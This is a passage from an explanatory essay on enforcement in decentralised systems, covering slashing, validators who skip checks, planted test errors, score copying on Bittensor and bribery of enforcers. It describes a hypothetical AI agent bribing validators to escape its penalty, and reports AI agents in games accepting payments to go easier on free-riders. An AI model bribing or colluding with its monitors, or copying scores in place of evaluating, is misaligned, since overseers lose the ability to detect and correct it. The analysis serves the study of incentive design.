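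The punishment can also be precise. *The cryptoeconomics of slashing*, published by a16z crypto, which invests in blockchain companies, argues that slashing penalizes a particular offender without harming validators who followed the rules. P2P Foundation's *Exploring the Potentials of Blockchain for Commons Governance* describes how communities could write their own rules for monitoring and graduated sanctions into contracts.

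If the agents solved the problem of stolen reports, rewards could cover even the cost of watching. *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* (2023) notes that some societies reward punishers by letting them take resources from the person they punish. A contract could likewise give the informer a third of the deposit. If a check costs 2, it is then worth making whenever the chance of catching a cheat is above 6 per cent.

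Code makes the threat of punishment credible and spreads the cost of enforcement far beyond the group. The bounty for catching cheaters is less reliable, because it stops covering the cost of watching once cheating becomes rare. Offchain Labs says that running a slasher is expensive and brings in income irregularly.

Chen and Golab's proof shows that pay gives validators a reason to turn up and agree with one another, but not that it gives them a reason to punish anyone. They are mainly concerned with whether validators keep their machines online and do their tasks, and they leave slashing out of the analysis. They also define a correct vote as one that agrees with validators holding at least two-thirds of the stake. If those validators approve blocks that leave out the seventh agent's penalty, the others are rewarded for joining them.

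*Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (2023) raises a similar doubt about research on cooperation between AI systems, namely whether agents would still coordinate robustly if researchers accounted for how secure the commitment devices really are.

Committing in advance has the drawback of limiting discretion. Alston and colleagues think some discretion is often desirable when decisions involve uncertainty, and that it can be hard to tell afterwards whether someone broke a rule or used good judgement. For example, a contract that counts deletions would fine an agent even for deleting a corrupt dataset entry. A few of the networks Alston and colleagues examined have appeals or outside bodies that can change a penalty, and some have no automated penalties.

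### Matching the roles

The pairings below are inferences, because work on slashing rarely draws on the experiments about punishment.

| On the blockchain | In the theory of punishment | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| Reporter | Peer punisher | One reporter can be enough, but cannot impose the fine |
| Validator | Inspector employed by a punishment fund | The inspector has no payoff in the models, while a validator has income and stake to protect |
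| Idle validator | Second-order free-rider | The idle validator collects pay for the work it skips |
| Briber | Defector | A defector in the models can only suffer the fine, not buy a way out |
| Cartel | Punishers who enforce a harmful rule | Cartel members agree on a plan and control the blocks that could carry penalties against them |
| Users who watch the validators | Punishers of non-punishers | Users cannot fine validators through the protocol unless other validators help |

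A bribed validator fits none of these roles well. Like a second-order free-rider, it fails to punish, but the free-rider only saves the cost of punishing, which was 0.7 per defector in the public goods game, however much the defector stood to lose. The bribed validator takes payment not to punish, and the seventh agent would pay up to 100 in total to bribe enough validators. Raising the deposit to 1,000 would make cheating more costly if enforcement worked, but it would also give the agent a reason to spend up to 1,000 on preventing enforcement.

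Peer punishers lose less as defectors become rare, but bribes to validators don't shrink, because each offender still has a penalty to avoid. A validator that hasn't seen a cheat in a year would find the next one's bribe just as tempting.

Validators may also decide differently from the players in evolutionary models, who copy others' success, so that second-order free-riders take over gradually. Chen and Golab describe validators who work out in advance what each choice will earn. Such a validator could accept a bribe the first time someone offers one, without having seen another validator profit from it, and many could accept in the same block.

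The same foresight can strengthen deterrence, since a calculating validator can fear a penalty it has never seen anyone suffer. The difference isn't absolute, because Zhang and Tian's validators also copy whichever conduct earned more. Alston and colleagues suggest that whole networks may imitate one another when choosing penalty rules, so that some of the variety among those rules reflects mimicry or chance rather than careful design.

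### Proving that a validator did nothing

A punishment fund's accounts show who hasn't paid, but a validator's failure to act is much harder to prove. A missing vote leaves no signed message as evidence, and the validator may have sent it over a slow connection. A proposer who leaves out the penalty against the seventh agent can claim the transaction never arrived.

*Accountable Liveness* (Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden, 2025) compares two failures by validators, approving conflicting versions of the ledger and failing to confirm a transaction by a deadline. When validators approve conflicting versions, a suitably designed protocol can always identify culprits, even if all but two of the validators are dishonest and messages arrive late. When they miss a deadline, under the usual security requirements, a protocol can identify culprits only if fewer than half the validators are dishonest and the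 network delivers messages on time more than half the time.

Among 100 validators, this kind of proof is useful only when 34 to 49 are dishonest. Fewer than 34 can't stop the others from reaching a quorum, and if 50 or more are dishonest, no protocol is guaranteed to identify them.

Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden's method starts from Tendermint, a widely used set of rules for reaching agreement. When a round passes without progress, each validator publishes the names of those it blames. If messages arrived on time in that round, honest validators don't blame one another, so no honest validator is blamed by a majority. Late messages can make honest validators look guilty, but if most rounds are on time, a validator that a majority blamed in most rounds must be dishonest. This rule can miss culprits, so they improve it by discarding rounds whose pattern of blame doesn't fit enough of the others.

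The method identifies fewer culprits as the network gets slower. By its formula, a system of 100 validators designed to handle up to 45 dishonest ones can identify about 34 if messages are always on time, 31 if the network is unreliable a tenth of the time, and 22 if it is unreliable a third of the time.

*SoK* (2026), a survey of Tendermint's design choices, adds that the method makes a stall punishable but doesn't get the blocked transaction confirmed. The method also counts validators rather than their stakes. This makes no difference in the example, where all stakes are equal, but on Ethereum one validator can have a weight of 2,048 ether and another only 32.

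Ethereum's inactivity leak is a cruder response because it takes stake from validators that are absent without establishing why. An honest validator with a broken connection loses stake just as one deliberately blocking a penalty does.

A dishonest validator can also withhold messages from some validators while behaving normally towards the rest. Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2026) prove in *Vigil* that outsiders can't distinguish this from a case in which the supposed victims are lying about an honest validator. In a network of 100 designed to tolerate 33 dishonest validators, a lone attacker could withhold messages from up to 33 others and nobody could prove it. The paper's proposed system can expose an attacker that withholds messages from 34.

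Making it easier to convict silent validators would put honest ones at risk. Cheng and colleagues tested two rules on a network that lost 2 per cent of messages. The first required accusations from one more validator than the number of dishonest ones the system tolerates, and it led to false accusations against 91.2 per cent of honest validators. The second required accusations from a majority of all validators, which reduced that share to 0.002 per cent. In the deterrence condition, the first rule would raise q almost as much as p, so being honest would do little to protect a validator from punishment.

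Even a perfect test for validators that fail to vote would miss an idle validator that votes on time without checking the block. Its signed vote looks exactly like the vote of a validator that checked.

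## Validators who are paid to check and do not

Each of the hundred validators behind the agents' contract earns the same reward for a yes vote whether or not it checked the block, so it can leave the checking to the others. Computer scientists call this the verifier's dilemma. *It Takes Two* (Zhao, Chen and Zhou, 2024) explains that if penalties work, nobody cheats, so checking never finds anything and validators stop doing it. The penalties then no longer work. The paper proves that if checking has a cost, honest work always passes, and validators can report only success or failure, no scheme of rewards and fines has an equilibrium in which everyone is always honest.

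Checking ordinary payments takes so little computation that validators may do it even when the reward doesn't quite cover the cost. The incentive to skip checks matters more for smart contracts, which can require much more computation, and for AI, where a validator may have to repeat part of the training to verify that someone trained a model properly.

### How often two validators check

Liu and Zeng (2025), in *Games in Public Announcement*, work out how often validators check in optimistic rollups, systems that save money by processing transactions away from the main blockchain. An aggregator processes a batch of transactions and posts only the result. A false result stands unless a validator challenges it within a set period.

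To illustrate the model with numbers, suppose an aggregator earns 4 for an honest result and 40 for a false one that stands, but loses a deposit of 60 if a validator catches the false result. Two validators each earn 1 when a result stands, and a check costs 0.3. A validator who alone catches a false result receives half the deposit, or 30, and if both catch it they get 15 each. A validator who skips the check when the other catches the aggregator pays a fine of 1.

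If the validators always checked, the aggregator would never cheat and they would be wasting their 0.3. If they never checked, the aggregator would always cheat, and a check would be worth far more than 0.3. In equilibrium, both sides therefore have to be unpredictable. If each validator checks with probability a, nobody checks with probability (1 − a)², and the aggregator earns as much by cheating as by being honest when

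40(1 − a)² − 60[1 − (1 − a)²] = 4.

This gives (1 − a)² = 0.64. Each validator checks 20 per cent of results, and 64 per cent get no check at all.

When the result is false, a validator who checks it gains 16 if the other validator also checks (receiving 15 instead of being fined 1) and 29 if the other doesn't (receiving 30 instead of 1). The average gain is 26.4, so validators are willing to check only if the aggregator cheats at least 0.3/26.4, or about 1.1 per cent, of the time.

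The same calculation with a smaller deposit or a larger fine gives the other rows of this table.

| Aggregator's deposit | Fine on a careless validator | Each validator checks | Aggregator cheats | False results that stand, as a share of all results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 50% | 10% | 2.5% |
| 60 | 1 | 20% | 1.1% | 0.7% |
| 8 | 50 | 50% | 1.1% | 0.27% |
| 60 | 50 | 20% | 0.8% | 0.53% |

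Raising the aggregator's deposit from 8 to 60 makes cheating rarer, but it also cuts checking from 50 to 20 per cent. Validators check less because there is less cheating to find, and because less checking is enough to deter an aggregator with more to lose.

Fining careless validators fifty times as much doesn't make them check any more often. How often they check depends only on how tempting cheating is to the aggregator. The heavier fine makes validators willing to keep checking at that rate even when cheating is rarer, so the aggregator cheats less often.

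Liu and Zeng recommend a smaller deposit to limit losses in the worst equilibrium, but whether that helps depends on the fine. The larger deposit is clearly better when the fine is 1, but it nearly doubles the share of false results that stand when the fine is 50. This is because a careless validator pays the fine only if someone else checked, and the larger deposit makes that less likely.

### More validators, no more checking

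Adding validators doesn't make it more likely that somebody checks. The aggregator still has to be indifferent between cheating and honesty, so the chance that nobody checks stays at 64 per cent. If a hundred validators all check equally often, each checks about one result in 225.

Liu and Zeng prove that in any equilibrium, each validator either never checks or checks only some of the time. There is always an equilibrium in which all of them sometimes check. There are also equilibria in which some never check when the reward for a successful challenge is large enough compared with the fine and the ordinary pay.

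With a deposit of 60 and a fine of 1, for example, one of the two validators can check 36 per cent of results while the other never checks and still collects its pay. The aggregator then cheats 1.03 per cent of the time, slightly less than the 1.14 per cent when the validators share the work, because the one who checks never has to split the reward.

Liu and Zeng suggest making checks cheaper, paying validators less for results that stand, and giving challengers a larger share of the confiscated deposit. They also suggest refunding part of the penalty to aggregators caught cheating, which they calculate would lead cheats to attempt smaller thefts.

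Giving challengers a larger share is also risky. *(Im)possibility of Incentive Design for Challenge-based Blockchain Protocols* (2025) points out that a dishonest proposer can open a second account and challenge itself. In the example, an aggregator that challenged itself first would recover 30 of its deposit of 60, and it would lose nothing if challengers received the whole deposit. The paper proves that incentives are generally easier to design when several challengers can win instead of only one.

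### Fines and planted errors

In a rollup, one validator who checks can stop a false result. On the agents' blockchain, a block needs 67 votes, so a single validator's check rarely changes the outcome. *BAR Nash Equilibrium and Application to Blockchain Design* analyzes this case. It calls malicious or faulty validators Byzantine, honest ones altruistic, and self-interested ones rational. All of them suffer a large loss if an invalid block becomes final, because their stakes lose value.

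Even that loss doesn't make rational validators check, because a self-interested validator will check only if its own vote could change the outcome. Among a hundred validators with a two-thirds quorum, one vote decides the fate of an invalid block only if exactly 66 others have voted for it. Rational validators who check would reject the block, so all 66 votes would have to come from Byzantine validators, and the remaining 34 could never finalize a valid block on their own. Honest checking is therefore never an equilibrium in the basic protocol with this quorum. Engineers design these systems so that they don't depend on any single machine, which weakens each validator's incentive to check.

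A fine for endorsing an invalid block puts the validator's own money at risk. If the reward is 1, a check costs 0.3 and the fine is 50, checking pays when at least 0.6 per cent of blocks (0.3/50) are invalid. In the model, Byzantine validators propose an invalid block whenever their turn comes, so the rational validators keep checking if at least one of the hundred validators is Byzantine and stop if none are.

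The paper proposes planting the missing errors, an idea from TrueBit, an earlier system for verifying computations. Now and then, a secret random draw gives the proposer of a block the right to make it invalid. The proposer waits to see who endorses the block, then reveals proof of the draw, such as a cryptographic signature that only the proposer could have made. The proposer collects the usual block reward, and everyone who endorsed the invalid block pays the fine.

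Checking is sure to beat blind endorsement if the share of trap blocks exceeds

(reward + cost of checking) / fine,

which is 1.3/50, or 2.6 per cent, in the example. This errs on the safe side, since 0.6 per cent would be enough if invalid blocks never reached a quorum. With both fines and traps, honest checking is an equilibrium for any number of Byzantine validators up to 33, and blind endorsement never is.

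A second bad equilibrium remains, in which rational validators neither check nor vote because they expect no block to reach a quorum. It can occur if fewer than 66 of the hundred validators are altruistic. Fining validators for not voting would also penalize honest ones whose connection has failed.

The traps don't stop validators from sharing the work either. One member of a group can check each block and tell the rest how to vote, which saves money but puts them all at risk if that member is malicious. Paying part of the fine to whoever reports an offender would tempt members to report each other, at least in a single round. Over many rounds, the group can exclude a member who reports the others, and the lost savings may outweigh the reward.

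The conference version of the paper, *BAR Nash Equilibrium and Application to Blockchain Design*, considers whether rational validators could discipline one another without fines or traps. Validators would respond to free-riding by blocking the chain for several rounds, so that free-riders lose rewards. This fails because Byzantine validators could trigger the punishments at will by pretending to free-ride.

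### Who plants the errors

Economists had already studied secret tests as a way to keep a monitor honest. In *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?*, Rahman (2012) asks how to motivate a monitor when checking takes effort and nobody else can see what the monitor saw. An earlier draft (Rahman 2010) opens with an example in which Ann, a restaurant owner, hires Bob to compare the till with the night's bills. If she pays him a flat wage, he won't bother to count, but if she pays a bonus for finding a discrepancy, he will report one without counting.

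Rahman proposes that Ann secretly take money from the till now and then. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a discrepancy, and on other nights only if he doesn't. Bob can't know which answer earns his wage unless he counts. Rahman notes that American airport security uses the same method when it superimposes images of bombs on inspectors' screens, and that police departments do too when they leave marked money near officers to see whether they hand it in.

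A second example shows what the tests cost. Robinson monitors a worker called Friday, at a cost of 1. Their employer usually tells Friday to work, but a tenth of the time secretly tells him to shirk, to test Robinson. Robinson earns 1.11 for correctly reporting work and 10 for correctly reporting shirking. If he always gives the same answer without looking, he earns 1 on average. If he monitors, he earns 2 on average and has 1 left after the cost of monitoring, so he does equally well either way, and slightly higher pay would make monitoring the better choice. If the employer tested him only one time in a hundred, the reward for spotting the test would have to rise to 100.

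Planted blocks involve the same trade-off as Rahman's tests between how often tests occur and how much is at stake in each, although Rahman uses rewards and the blockchain design uses fines. This comparison is an inference, since the blockchain paper doesn't cite Rahman.

Rahman also explains why the tests don't need an endless chain of further monitors. The tests can expose any shortcut that changes what the monitor reports. If a shortcut produces the same reports as full checking would, whatever the workers do, the monitor still catches those who cheat, so nobody needs to prevent it.

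It matters who sets the tests. Friday can't set them if he also pays Robinson, because he could decide to shirk and then work instead, which would make Robinson's answer wrong and save Friday from paying Robinson's wage. Robinson can't be the employer, because he would have to pay Friday himself and so would never confirm that Friday had worked. Ann can set the tests because she wants an accurate count and has committed in advance to the terms of Bob's pay.

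On a blockchain, the trap design gives Ann's job to a randomly chosen proposer, whose signature proves that the error was a test. The proposer doesn't pay the other validators, so it lacks Friday's reason to spoil the test. But it earns only the usual reward, so it neither gains nor loses by planting an error instead of proposing a normal block. It could skip the test by proposing a valid block, and nobody else would know that a test was due.

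The proposer could also warn its friends. Rahman acknowledges the same weakness, since Friday can tell Robinson what the employer asked him to do. Rahman's payments can remove Friday's reason to share that information for free, but they can't stop Robinson from buying it unless there is another worker.

In *SEDULity* (2025), the computer that trains an AI model hides a numbered flag in each stage of the work, and verifiers earn extra for finding the less common flags. The trainer must later reveal the flags for its work to pass verification, which gives it a reason to cooperate. *VeriLLM* (2025), a system for verifying the output of language models, sends test jobs and real jobs in the same format so that workers can't work hard only on the tests.

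### Copied scores on Bittensor

A blockchain can compare validators' reports with one another when nobody has planted a known answer to check them against. In *Distributed Ledgers and the Governance of Money*, Auer, Monnet and Shin (2021) propose that any validator whose report differs from the supermajority's be barred from future trading and validating. A validator who approves records without checking them then risks being barred if the others check and reject a bad one. But a validator who can see the others' reports first can copy them instead of checking.

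Bittensor is a network that pays people, called miners, to provide AI services such as answering queries or supplying computing power. Each service has its own subnet, where validators score the miners. The subnet combines these scores, called weights, into a consensus that determines the miners' pay. *Weight Copying in Bittensor*, a working paper dated 29 May 2024 from Opentensor, the organization that develops the network, reports that some validators copied others' scores instead of evaluating miners, and earned as much as honest validators or sometimes more. Validators earned more the closer their scores were to the consensus, so copying the latest consensus could pay better than an honest assessment that differed from it.

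Opentensor proposed a commit-and-reveal scheme. Each validator first submits a cryptographic fingerprint of its scores, which fixes them without revealing them, and publishes the scores only after a delay, so a copier can see only old scores. Opentensor proves that copying can then earn less than honest work, but the proof assumes that the right scores change unpredictably from round to round. If miners' quality hardly changes, old scores are nearly as good as new ones.

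Opentensor tested the scheme by replaying historical data from 30 subnets with an artificial copier that held 5 per cent of the stake on each. On 20 subnets, hiding the scores for long enough pushed the copier's earnings per unit of stake below the median validator's. The required delay ranged from 1.2 hours on five subnets to 22.8 hours on two. No delay that Opentensor tried was enough on the other 10.

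Even where the scheme worked, the copier had little reason to quit. A validator that stops copying can delegate its stake to an honest one, which by default keeps 18 per cent of the earnings as a fee. Copying therefore remains worthwhile unless it earns less than 82 per cent of what the median validator earns, which happened on none of the 30 subnets. Longer delays also slow the evaluation of new miners, who may lose their place on the network before their scores appear.

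Bittensor offered commit-and-reveal from version 7.0.1, according to its guide *Commit Reveal*, last edited in September 2024. Opentensor's *Amplifying the Weight-copying Penalty in Bittensor*, dated 12 July 2024, proposes supplementing the feature with a further penalty meant to make copiers either do the work or delegate their stake. According to Taostats' *Commit Reveal 3.0*, a new version of commit-and-reveal that encrypts the scores for several scoring periods followed in December 2024.

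TAO Daily's *TrustedStake Pledges to Fight Weight Copying* reports that TrustedStake, a firm that stakes money for customers, later said copiers' advantage had become "negligible". But the firm partly credited its own system and gave no measurements comparable to Opentensor's. Bittensor's *The Weight Copying Problem*, updated in August 2026, still explains to subnet owners how to prevent copying.

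Opentensor's first paper also suggested planting occasional tests with known answers, with penalties that grow as the tests become rarer, but left the idea for future work. Such tests suit weather forecasts better than generated images or text summaries, which have no single correct score. For those, Opentensor proposed peer prediction, which pays a validator according to how well its report predicts another validator's.

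Zhao and colleagues combine peer prediction with planted flags so that an honest verifier can expect to recover the cost of checking, while one who skips the check can't expect to earn anything. The scheme can withstand some malicious verifiers, but its basic guarantees assume that the other verifiers are honest, so they don't apply when a verifier expects the rest to skip their checks.

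## What happens when the punishing institution can be bribed

A validator that checks every block may still take a bribe to leave an offence unpunished. Researchers have studied such bribes in evolutionary models and laboratory games, mostly with a single enforcer. These studies are about governments and police forces, so applying their results to validators is an inference.

### Adding bribers to the punishment fund

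Abdallah, Sayed and colleagues (2013), in *Corruption Drives the Emergence of Civil Society*, extended the model that Sigmund and colleagues had used to compare peer punishers with a punishment fund. Groups of five, drawn from a population of 100, play the public goods game. A contribution is again 1 and the pot triples. People choose among seven strategies:

- cooperators contribute to the pot but don't pay for punishment
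- defectors contribute nothing
- loners stay out of the game for a small fixed payoff
- peer punishers contribute, and pay 0.7 to take 0.7 from each defector or briber
- pool punishers contribute, and pay a fee G of 0.7 into the fund
- bribers contribute nothing, and pay the authority that runs the fund a share K of the fee
- hybrid punishers contribute, pay the fee and also punish directly.

K is one half, so a bribe costs 0.35. The authority fines everyone who has paid neither the fee nor a bribe, including peer punishers. The fine is B for each person in the group who paid the fee.

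When a briber plays with four pool punishers, everyone collects 2.4 from the pot. The briber ends with 2.05 and each pool punisher with 0.7. A defector who offered no bribe would lose 2.8 if B were 0.7. Among four peer punishers, the bribe is wasted because each one fines the briber directly, leaving him with −0.75.

People in this model rarely try a new strategy at random, so at any moment almost everyone uses the same one. The long-run percentages below are the share of time each strategy prevails.

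| Strategy | Weak central fines | Very heavy central fines | Very heavy fines, with hybrid punishers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer punishers | 93% | 10% | 0.4% |
| Pool punishers | 1% | 35% | 1.3% |
| Hybrid punishers | – | – | 96% |
| Bribers | 1% | 19% | 0.7% |
| Defectors | 2% | 11% | 0.4% |
| Cooperators | 1% | 3% | 0.1% |
| Loners | 2% | 20% | 0.8% |

When there are bribers but no hybrid punishers, people contribute to the pot about 95 per cent of the time if central fines are weak, but only 49 per cent of the time if the fines are very heavy. When there are no bribers, heavier fines only help pool punishers take over sooner.

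### How heavy fines backfire

Suppose everyone is a peer punisher and one person switches to paying into the fund. Each of the others has a chance of only 4 in 99 of being in a group with that person, so the expected fine is B × 4/99. Paying the fee costs 0.7 every time. With a population of M and groups of N, the newcomer earns more than the peer punishers when

B × (N − 1)/(M − 1) > G, or B > G(M − 1)/(N − 1).

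With these numbers, the threshold is 0.7 × 99/4, or about 17.3. Above it, peer punishers start paying the fee and stop punishing directly. Nobody then fines the first briber, who earns far more than the surrounding pool punishers, and others copy the briber. Once everyone is a briber, nobody contributes and each person loses 0.35, so people prefer to stay out or stop paying the bribe.

At a second threshold of about 42, the expected fine exceeds the 1.7 that a pool punisher spends on the contribution and fee combined. A single pool punisher can then take over a population of defectors, which gives bribers a new institution to exploit.

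Heavy fines do damage in this model because the authority fines peer punishers as tax evaders and leaves bribers alone, so a larger fine (B) removes the only people who would punish a briber. The fines also have to be very large to have this effect. At the first threshold, one person's fee of 0.7 pays for a fine of 17.3. In a population of 1,000, the threshold would be about 175, because people would run into the lone fee-payer less often. In one simulation, cooperation deteriorated at a fine of only 7, although loners there earned 1 instead of 0.1.

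### Paying taxes and punishing directly

Hybrid punishers bear more costs than anyone else, yet they prevail 96 per cent of the time under very heavy fines. The fund's fines keep people paying the fee, and hybrid punishers themselves fine the bribers that the authority lets off. Direct and central punishment therefore support each other, whereas in the model without hybrids the fund drove out direct punishment. The version Abdallah and colleagues published in 2014 adds that hybrids also prevail at other values of the bribe and of the cost of direct punishment.

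The combination still has one weakness, the second-order free-rider problem. When nobody cheats, hybrid and pool punishers both earn 1.3, so pool punishers, who pay the fee but never punish anyone themselves, can spread by chance, and bribers can then return. If the authority also fined people who only paid the fee, hybrid punishers would prevail permanently. Abdallah and colleagues compare this with rules that fine taxpayers who fail to register for jury duty.

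It is less clear why a population would want the fund. The fee leaves hybrids poorer than peer punishers, and cooperation is about as stable with either. Abdallah and colleagues concede this. They suggest that a real institution might combine many people's views about who deserves punishment, so that individual mistakes cancel out, though the players in their model never make such mistakes.

The authority in the model is also still automatic. It accepts every bribe, and nobody receives the money. *Evolutionary dynamics of cooperation in a population with probabilistic corrupt enforcers* (2019) notes that most models of corruption assume that offenders always bribe and corrupt enforcers always accept. In its own model, offenders offer bribes only some of the time, and corrupt enforcers accept them only some of the time.

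### A leader who can keep the money

Muthukrishna (2018) argues in *Corruption, Cooperation, and the Evolution of Prosocial Institutions* that bribery is itself a form of cooperation, in which two people help each other in a way that harms the larger group. In an experiment published in 2017, *Corrupting cooperation and how anti-corruption strategies may backfire*, Muthukrishna, Francois and colleagues gave the enforcer a payoff and let real people decide whether to offer and accept bribes.

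The 274 participants came from a Canadian subject pool and played in groups of four to seven. Each had 10 points a round to divide between themselves, the common pot and a leader. The software picked the leader at random every round, so nobody could build a reputation. For each player, the leader had to choose between accepting the payment, imposing a fine and doing nothing. A fixed tax paid for the fines, and leaders couldn't keep what they didn't spend. The instructions never described the payments as bribes.

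Contributions were 25 per cent lower than in the same game without bribery, a loss of about 1.4 of the 10 points each round.

Muthukrishna and colleagues also varied the leader's strength. A weak leader took 1 point from a player for each tax point spent, and a strong leader took 3. Strong leaders had about twice the odds of accepting a bribe that weak leaders had, and less than a third of the odds of doing nothing.

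The payoffs help explain this. Each point in the pot returned 0.3 to every player in some groups and 0.6 in others, while a leader received the full value of each point paid as a bribe. A leader who can hurt people therefore gains more by punishing those who offer no bribe than by punishing those who contribute too little. In the groups with the lower return, strong leaders raised contributions when they could not take bribes and reduced them when they could.

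In this experiment, power did harm by letting leaders demand money, whereas in the evolutionary model heavy fines did harm by driving out peer punishers. Neither kind of harm occurs in every setting. *Effects of interconnections among corruption, institutional punishment, and economic factors* (Liu and Chen, 2022) analyzes an evolutionary version of the bribery game and finds that stronger leaders can sustain contributions when returns from the pot are low, provided that defectors are more inclined to bribe than cooperators are.

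### Publishing the bribes

Muthukrishna and colleagues then tested two kinds of transparency. Partial transparency showed players how much the leader had put into the pot. Full transparency also showed the other players' contributions and bribes, without names, and how the leader responded to each.

Full transparency raised contributions in three of the four combinations of leader strength and return from the pot. It worked best with strong leaders and a low return, where it reversed almost all of the drop in contributions that bribery had caused (0.47 of 0.53 standard deviations). With weak leaders and a low return, full transparency made no difference and partial transparency reduced contributions further.

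When contributing brought little and leaders had little power to punish free-riders, players who looked at the leader's contribution mostly learned that leaders didn't contribute either. In Muthukrishna's later account, people in such places learn from transparency how much to pay in bribes, rather than whether to pay.

The leaders in this experiment couldn't punish anyone whose bribe they had accepted. Baltaji and Varshney (2026), in *When Transparency Backfires*, removed that restriction in 4,320 games between AI agents. When GPT-5.6 Luna played every role and leaders were told only to maximize their own earnings, they still fined free-riders who offered payments, but by an average of 1.8 points, compared with 7.7 for those who didn't. Claude Haiku 5.5 players rarely offered payments. When one player always contributed nothing and offered the leader a single point, publishing the record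 of contributions, offers and fines significantly reduced group earnings in five of six conditions.

### When honest people have to pay

Economists call it collusive bribery when a speeding driver pays a police officer to escape a fair penalty, and harassment bribery when a driver pays because the officer threatens to invent an offence. In *Cooperation, Bribery, and the Rule of Law*, Freidin, Schmelz and Fischbacher (2023) designed an experiment to separate the effects of the two.

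In one experiment, 244 students in Bahía Blanca, Argentina, played 20 rounds in groups of three citizens and one official. Each citizen had 20 points and could put any number into a common pot, where every point returned 0.39 to each citizen and 0.13 to the official. In half of the groups, citizens could then offer the official 5 further points. An official who accepted a citizen's offer couldn't punish that citizen in that round. Punishing a citizen cost the official 2 points, regardless of the size of the fine.

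The groups also differed in how much the official could take. Under the protective rule, the fine could not exceed what the citizen had withheld from the pot, so someone who contributed all 20 points could not be fined. Without protection, the official could also take what a citizen had earned from the pot, so even full contributors could lose points.

Citizens contributed about 10 points on average when there was no bribery and the protective rule applied. Bribery reduced this by almost 40 per cent in groups without protection, but made no significant difference in groups with it. When there was no bribery, contributions were not significantly lower in groups without protection.

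People who contributed less than their group's average offered bribes about three-quarters of the time under both rules. Those who contributed the average or more did so 33 per cent of the time when the rule protected them and 56 per cent when it didn't. Without protection, high contributors who offered no bribe lost an average of 4.5 points to fines, compared with 0.2 for those who offered one. Freidin and colleagues can't be certain that officials meant these fines as threats, but high contributors who had been fined were more likely to offer a bribe in the next round.

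With protection, citizens could avoid a fine by bribing or by contributing more. Those who bribed contributed about 4 points less than citizens in the groups without bribery, and those who didn't bribe contributed about 3.5 points more, so the average hardly changed. Some of the gap between the two may reflect which citizens chose to bribe.

Freidin and colleagues conclude that collusive bribery need not reduce a society's total contributions, at least over the twenty rounds of their experiment. That may be too few rounds to be sure, because contributions fell by 0.15 to 0.19 points a round in the groups with bribery and did not decline significantly in the groups without it. The fall occurred whether or not the rule protected high contributors.

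The result also suggests another reading of the Canadian experiment, where leaders could fine generous contributors as well as free-riders. Some of the 25 per cent fall in contributions may have come from honest players who had learned that contributing didn't protect them from fines.

### From one authority to a hundred validators

The agents' contract works much like the protective rule, since it confiscates a deposit only on proof of cheating. Validators therefore can't threaten an honest agent with a fine unless enough of them are willing to approve an invalid block. They could still harass it more mildly by demanding payment to include its ordinary transactions.

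The case for combining direct and central punishment also applies here. If the seventh agent bribes validators to leave out its penalty, the other nine can still refuse to use its data or deal with it. The contract doesn't fine agents for punishing a cheat themselves, so a larger deposit need not drive out direct punishment as the heavy fines did in the model. It might still do so if the agents trusted the contract so much that they stopped checking one another.

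Transparency is harder to apply to a blockchain. Players in the experiment saw the bribes themselves, while a blockchain shows only that a penalty is missing, which a lost message could also explain.

The greatest difference is the number of people to bribe. In all of these games, one leader or authority decides alone. On the agents' blockchain, bribing a single proposer only delays the penalty. To block the penalty permanently, the seventh agent could pay 34 of the 100 validators to vote against any block that contains it, which is enough to prevent a quorum.

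More enforcers don't necessarily make bribery more expensive. *Institutions of public judgment established by social contract and taxation* (Kessinger and Plotkin, 2024) models an institution whose members judge people's conduct and announce who has a good reputation. A tax pays the members' salaries. Auditors catch some of the members who take bribes, and those members lose their salary and job. A member therefore accepts any bribe larger than the salary multiplied by the chance of getting caught.

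Suppose the tax raises 100 a round and auditors catch a tenth of bribed members. A single member would earn 100 and accept any bribe above 10. A hundred members would earn 1 each and accept any bribe above 0.1, so bribing all of them would still cost about 10. If bribing 34 of them were enough, the cost would fall to 3.4.

Unlike these members, each validator also has a stake to lose. Adding validators with stakes of their own could raise the total price, but only if taking the bribe put those stakes at risk. Ethereum slashes validators for two offences, which don't include leaving out a transaction or voting against a valid block.

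Paying enforcers more also has mixed effects. In Kessinger and Plotkin's model, a higher tax raises enforcers' salaries and therefore the size of bribes. Suppose there are 100 people, the institution detects a tenth of tax evaders, and auditors catch a twentieth of the institution's corrupt members. A higher tax then makes cooperation more secure against people who bribe in every round, but less secure against people who bribe only after they are detected. The second group seldom pays the higher bribe, while honest people pay the higher tax every round. The seventh agent is like the second group, since it needs the validators' help only once somebody has proof against it.

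In the evolutionary model, a bribe costs 0.35 whether the fine is 0.7 or 70, but the amount the seventh agent would pay depends on when it bribes. Before it cheats, planning to bribe its way out is worthwhile only if the bribes total less than the 20 it would gain. Once somebody has submitted the proof, it would pay almost its whole deposit of 100.

Validators who could jointly hold out for a bribe of 90 would deter cheating about as well as honest ones, because an agent wouldn't pay 90 to gain 20. This may be why large bribes aren't always harmful in theory. *Supervised cooperation on interdependent public goods games* (2024) found that large fines and bribes made it easier for cooperation to emerge. But the seventh agent needs to bribe only 34 of the hundred validators, and validators who compete for its money have a reason to ask for less.

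The seventh agent also has to bribe all 34 validators. In the laboratory, a bribe to one leader protected the player who paid it, whatever anyone else did. If the agent pays 33 validators in advance and no more will accept, the other 67 can finalize the penalty, and the agent loses both the bribes and the deposit.

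## Paying validators to look away

### What a deposit of 100 can buy

To escape its penalty, the seventh agent needs 34 of the 100 validators to refuse every block that contains the penalty. It can offer them almost its whole deposit of 100, which is at most about 2.94 each, or 0.29 per block if they have to keep refusing for ten blocks.

A validator who refuses a block loses the reward for voting on it, about 0.000014 ether on Ethereum by Chen and Golab's formula. *Bribers, Bribers on The Chain, Is Resisting All in Vain?* (Soóki-Tóth, Seres and colleagues, 2025) gives a price of $3,708 per ether for July 2025, which makes the reward worth about 5 cents. If the agent's deposit is $100, the bribe is 29 cents per block, more than five times what the validator gives up.

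The 34 may not have to refuse many blocks. Proposers who know about the refusals know that a block containing the penalty will fail and that they will lose the reward for proposing it. Even a proposer who has taken no bribe then has a reason to leave the penalty out, and the 34 can go on voting and earning as usual.

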